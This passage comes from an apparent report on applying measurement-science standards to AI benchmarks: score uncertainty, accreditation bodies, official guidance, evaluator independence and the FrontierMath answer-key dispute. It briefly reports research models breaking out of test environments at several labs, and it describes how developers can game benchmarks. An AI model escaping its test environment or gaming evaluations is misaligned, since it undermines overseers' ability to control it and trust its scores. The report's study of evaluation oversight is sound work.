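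Their objection applies strongly to AI tests, since "reasoning ability" has no single true value. The old definition is more useful here because it gives an evaluator a practical test of what to include. The uncertainty figure should cover the choice of prompt, because an evaluator can try ten reasonable prompts and measure the spread in points. It should leave out doubt about whether BBQ measures bias, which nobody can express in points of BBQ accuracy. A bathroom scale accurate to 0.1 kilograms may still be a poor measure of fitness, but changing its label to "± 20 kilograms" would only make it a worse measure of weight.

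The best argument for including it anyway is that people copy numbers into tables without the caveats. A buyer who sees "bias: 92% ± 4 points" will probably never read a footnote about reasoning. But the evaluator can change the score's name, which people copy along with the number. The label "BBQ accuracy: 92% ± 4 points" describes only what the test measured, so a buyer who wants to know about bias has to ask how BBQ accuracy relates to it.

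When several tests are meant to measure the same thing, an evaluator can also report how much their results differ. If a model ranks 3rd, 9th and 20th out of 53 on three tests of refusal, a buyer learns more from those three ranks than from an average of 11th with an error bar.

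## Which institutions could hold the standards

A buyer who reads "BBQ accuracy: 92% ± 4 points" has to trust whoever calculated both numbers. A water laboratory's customer needs less trust, because outside organisations check the laboratory, its reference samples and the people who do the checking. Parts of such a system exist for AI, but most are new, voluntary or limited to one country.

### Six jobs

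A national institute or a commercial producer issues reference samples and keeps the stock in good condition. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks testing laboratories against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Its assessors watch staff at work, read the records and list the tests each laboratory is competent to do. Accreditation bodies also check producers of reference samples against ISO 17034. Other organisers run proficiency tests, which compare laboratories with each other. Accreditation bodies inspect each other and agree to accept each other's decisions, so a customer in London can rely on a test report from Hanoi. ILAC, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, has extended Vietnam's part in this arrangement to producers of reference samples and organisers of proficiency tests.

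Many organisations issue AI test sets, but without certificates. NIST keeps hidden data for its blind tests, but so far for only three tasks. MLCommons has broader plans. In February 2026, it announced an assurance programme with private benchmarks, official tests and a risk label for non-specialist buyers (MLCommons, 2026). Developers will also be able to take practice tests while they tune a model, so MLCommons will have to keep the practice items separate from the official ones and limit how many practice scores it gives out.

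Singapore has gone furthest in accrediting testers. Businesses there struggled to identify capable AI testing firms because nobody had clearly defined a qualified one, according to Singapore EDB (2026), the government's economic development board. The non-profit AI Verify Foundation launched an accreditation scheme in October, which AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes as one of three new safety initiatives. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it checks a firm's testing services against published guidelines and reviews the firm's finances, staffing and track record. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe.

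The scheme is also meant to promote the industry it checks. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore, and the foundation may introduce them to customers. The published criteria do not include a blind test with known answers. A dummy model with planted faults, like the one described earlier, would be an inexpensive way to test firms before admitting them.

In Britain, UKAS has accredited BSI, the national standards body, to certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how a company governs its use of AI, so a company could deserve it and still publish a score based on a faulty answer key.

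| Job | Who does it for physical measurement | Closest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue references | National institutes, commercial producers | Benchmark makers such as MLCommons and Epoch AI | No stated error rate for the answer key |
| Keep references | The same organisations | NIST's blind-testing programme, owners of private benchmarks | Few tasks, and owners who may depend on developers |
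| Accredit laboratories | UKAS and its counterparts | AI Verify Foundation | One country, no published blind test |
| Accredit reference producers | UKAS and its counterparts | None known | The whole job |
| Run comparisons | BIPM's committees, proficiency-test organisers | The international network's joint exercises | No regular rounds that a laboratory can fail |
| Recognise each other's certificates | National institutes and accreditation bodies, by agreement | None known | The whole job |

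Singapore and the United States have taken a small step towards mutual recognition. AI Verify Foundation describes a document that matches Singapore's testing framework to NIST's risk framework, part by part. The document saves companies duplicate paperwork, but neither country has to accept the other's scores.

The lack of accreditation for test-set producers is probably the most harmful gap, because accrediting laboratories does not correct a faulty answer key that they all use.

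### What official guidance asks for

An assessor needs a written standard to check against. Four documents come closest to such a standard for AI scores, but only the EU code is backed by a regulator.

| Document | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Draft; comments closed on 31 March 2026 | Voluntary |
| The international network's guide to automated evaluation | Published in July 2026 | Voluntary |
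| NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework | Draft; comments closed on 6 October 2026 | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use | Developers choose whether to sign, but the AI Act binds them either way |

NIST wrote its draft of AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff who run tests. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The draft concentrates on what models can do. Princeton University researchers urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough.

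The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guide for outside evaluators on NIST's draft. The guide recommends private items, human checks on automated scoring, and dividing a benchmark into three parts. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjusts prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the rest, and reports a score only on the remaining 20% to 30%. This stops the evaluator from tuning prompts to the scored items, but it leaves only 100 to 150 items for the score on a 500-item test. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard uncertainty from the choice of items rises from 1.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 4.0. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

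Another of its recommendations could weaken an evaluator's independence. A cloud company may run a model in a degraded form, so the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's scores and investigating large differences. This is a good way to find faults, but an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when a result differs from the developer's will tend to agree with the developer. Preregistration, which the network also describes as good practice, would help if the evaluator listed the checks in advance and ran them regardless of the first score.

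The guide does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It recommends that evaluators inspect items by hand where possible, but sets no limit on the share of wrong answers in an answer key. It also leaves out AI agents, which UK AISI says the network plans to address next.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out four stages for an organisation to design its own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The organisation designs a set of "events", like those in a decathlon, and each event provides data on something it wants to know. A hospital and a bank would therefore design different assessments of the same model. Each could make a better decision about whether to use the model, but nobody could compare their results without some shared events.

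The EU code's requirements for validity and reproducibility apply to developers of models that could pose systemic risks. Developers who sign the code must also give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026), and that access must be free (Fortune, 2026). Those who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and restrict their sale, according to LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells evaluations. The office can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

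A regulator with these powers still has to decide when an evaluation is valid enough. It could apply the one-third rule for field weights to errors in the answer key.

### Comparing the candidates

The organisations with the best access to AI models tend to be the least independent of the companies that make them.

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Access to models | Money and staff | Legal force |
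|---|---|---|---|---|
| National metrology institutes | High | Whatever developers offer | Small budgets, strong in measurement | Usually none over AI |
| Government AI institutes | High, but they answer to their governments | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Public money, AI specialists | Usually none |
| Non-profits | Depends on who pays | By agreement | Limited | None |
| EU AI Office | High | Can demand it | Public money, can appoint outside experts | Fines and sales restrictions |
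| Developers | None | Complete | By far the most | Control over their own releases |

NPL, a national metrology institute, wants to develop an on-demand service that gives confidence in specific aspects of AI systems, and to become a point of reference for assessing the quality of data, including synthetic data. It also expects most metrology institutes to need partners to study the social effects of AI, since their own staff are unlikely to have that expertise.

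Government AI institutes see models earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, according to The Next Web. It had agreements with only two companies until 2026 and has since added Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre is part of NIST, so US measurement experts and AI testers work in one organisation, whereas Britain's work in two. But a government institute also represents its government's interests. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, as well as for rigorous measurement, so a buyer in Brazil might reasonably prefer a reference that several governments had checked.

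Among the non-profits, AVERI has the stricter funding rule. It refuses money from leading AI companies and their executives, and took no payment for its double-blind test of Google's model, according to MINT Lab. Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG back MLCommons' assurance programme. Their support makes developers more likely to use the programme, but two of the four also sell AI models that it could test.

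Developers have the most money, staff and access, but outsiders cannot check their most important findings. Holz's *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?* gives the example of the research models that broke out of test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them.

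One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It therefore proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is moving into this work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about timing is sound. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to find unexpected behaviour but a poor choice to keep an answer key, since they would work alongside the people whose model the key is meant to test.

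Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator. Suppose five honest laboratories tend to give the same model different scores, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer that always hires the one that gives the highest scores will gain about 2.3 points on average. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US body that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies. Neutral assignment would remove that gain. The plan's weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could stay out.

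Congress could make outside checks harder to avoid. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The article argues that the bill would also create a market for evaluators, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would bring in money and staff, but auditors who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, auditors would need to be assigned to companies neutrally or given regular blind tests.

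No single candidate should do all six jobs. Metrology institutes are best suited to writing the procedure for certifying a test set and running comparisons, because this work requires neutrality and statistical skill more than large computers. Government AI institutes are best placed to keep the tests on weapons and hacking, because their staff can get security clearance. Accreditation bodies could check test-set producers, as they already check producers of chemical reference materials, if somebody wrote the technical criteria. Developers should supply models and report faults, but should never hold the answer key.

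### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI held most of the answer key to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, and most of the people who wrote the problems apparently did not know.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote it had signed confidentiality agreements and had instructions not to email problems or put them in online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The previous best was 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

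In January 2025 a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder reported that, according to the post, most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

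Critics raised several objections on the forum. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and would not have wanted to help a developer improve its models. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and one contributor doubted that anybody could check even a written promise. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running the problems on many small experimental models and keeping the design changes that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access to the problems.

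The 50 held-back problems gave less protection than they seemed to. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described them on the forum as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote around the same time that the set was still in development. The mathematician personally believed the 25% result was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Even a finished set of 50 held-back problems would have revealed only a large distortion. If a model scores about 25% on both sets, the standard uncertainty is 2.7 points for the 250 open problems and 6.1 points for the 50 held-back ones. The difference between the two scores then has an expanded uncertainty of about 13 points. If access had raised o3's score on the open problems from 15% to 25%, the comparison would probably not have shown the increase.

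Besiroglu apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Ordinary laboratories often test products for the companies that make them, so payment alone was not the problem. One forum commenter objected only to the secrecy, not to the funding or the access. Disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part, but OpenAI would still have had an advantage over its competitors. The permission clause was also a serious flaw. An outside auditor would have needed the consent of a company whose own scores depended on the answer key, and Epoch AI later found errors in a large share of FrontierMath's problems.

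ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with a model's developer, and that impartial outside bodies keep the hidden test data. The FrontierMath contract would have met neither recommendation. A better contract would let a developer fund a benchmark while someone else owns it, holds the answers and chooses the auditor.

### Arguments over a metrology of AI

Supporters of a metrology of AI want scores that people can use to manage risk. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a 2025 conference on AI safety, calls for better metrology so that measurements of AI risk are precise and repeatable. Perrier hopes a formal theory of measurement would connect AI tests with the risk calculations engineers already use. An engineer who knows how often a valve fails, and how uncertain that figure is, can calculate the risk for a whole plant, but benchmark scores seldom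 allow this kind of calculation.

Some critics object that commerce and culture shape what benchmarks measure, so careful statistics would only make somebody's priorities look neutral. FrontierMath is evidence of commercial influence, since it measures what a paying customer wanted measured. The joint language tests are evidence of cultural influence, since the English and French markers judged similar answers differently.

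Commercial demand also influences which physical references exist, such as the one for infant formula. This does not harm the measured values as long as the customer cannot influence them. Culture is harder to handle because no physical constant defines a harmful answer. A certificate could state whose definition it uses, as it should for a key based on any other convention. But metrologists cannot decide which abilities deserve a test, and developers tend to improve whatever raises test scores.

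Other critics doubt that current evaluations provide much evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the evaluators' science and independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes the problem. An evaluator who works inside the company and has a full copy of the model still needs a test whose errors someone has measured. This strong criticism of current practice also supports the case for more metrology.

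**Standards take too long.** The first international standard for AI testing took five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'*. Singapore has proposed another, on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. TechNode Global reports that the proposal was on the agenda of an international committee meeting in April 2026. If this standard also takes five years, it will be ready in about 2031, long after today's models have gone out of use.

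Slow standards committees need not delay new tests, because the procedure can change slowly while the tests change quickly. ISO 17034 does not name specific materials such as lead or water, so a producer can certify a new one without waiting for a committee. A standard for AI test sets could similarly specify how to estimate the error rate of an answer key and leave out the questions. Less formal guidance can also be produced faster. For example, the international network published its guide 20 months after it was founded.

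Cost is another objection. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the cost of certification was a barrier for many British AI assurance firms in discussions of how to check their quality. Singapore avoids this by charging no fees, but somebody else has to pay for the assessors.

Auditing an answer key can cost much less than building one. A forum commenter estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, with payments of up to $1,000 per problem. Paying other mathematicians $1,000 per problem to solve a random 100 of the 300 would have cost Epoch AI $100,000, or 5% to 25% of the estimated total. If 42% of the problems had errors, the audit would have estimated that share to within about 8 percentage points. Difficult problems might require higher fees, but even a much smaller audit would have shown that the key had serious problems.

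**An official standard may entrench a poor test.** Once a law or purchasing contract names a benchmark, developers will train for it and officials will be reluctant to replace it. ISED warns that rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming or limit innovation, and rigid tests may do the same. Expiry dates help, because somebody has to renew the certificate or let the test lapse. Regulators can also specify the property they care about and the largest uncertainty they will accept, instead of naming a benchmark, and let evaluators use any certified test that qualifies. This requires at least two organisations to produce certified tests of the same property, and so far none does.
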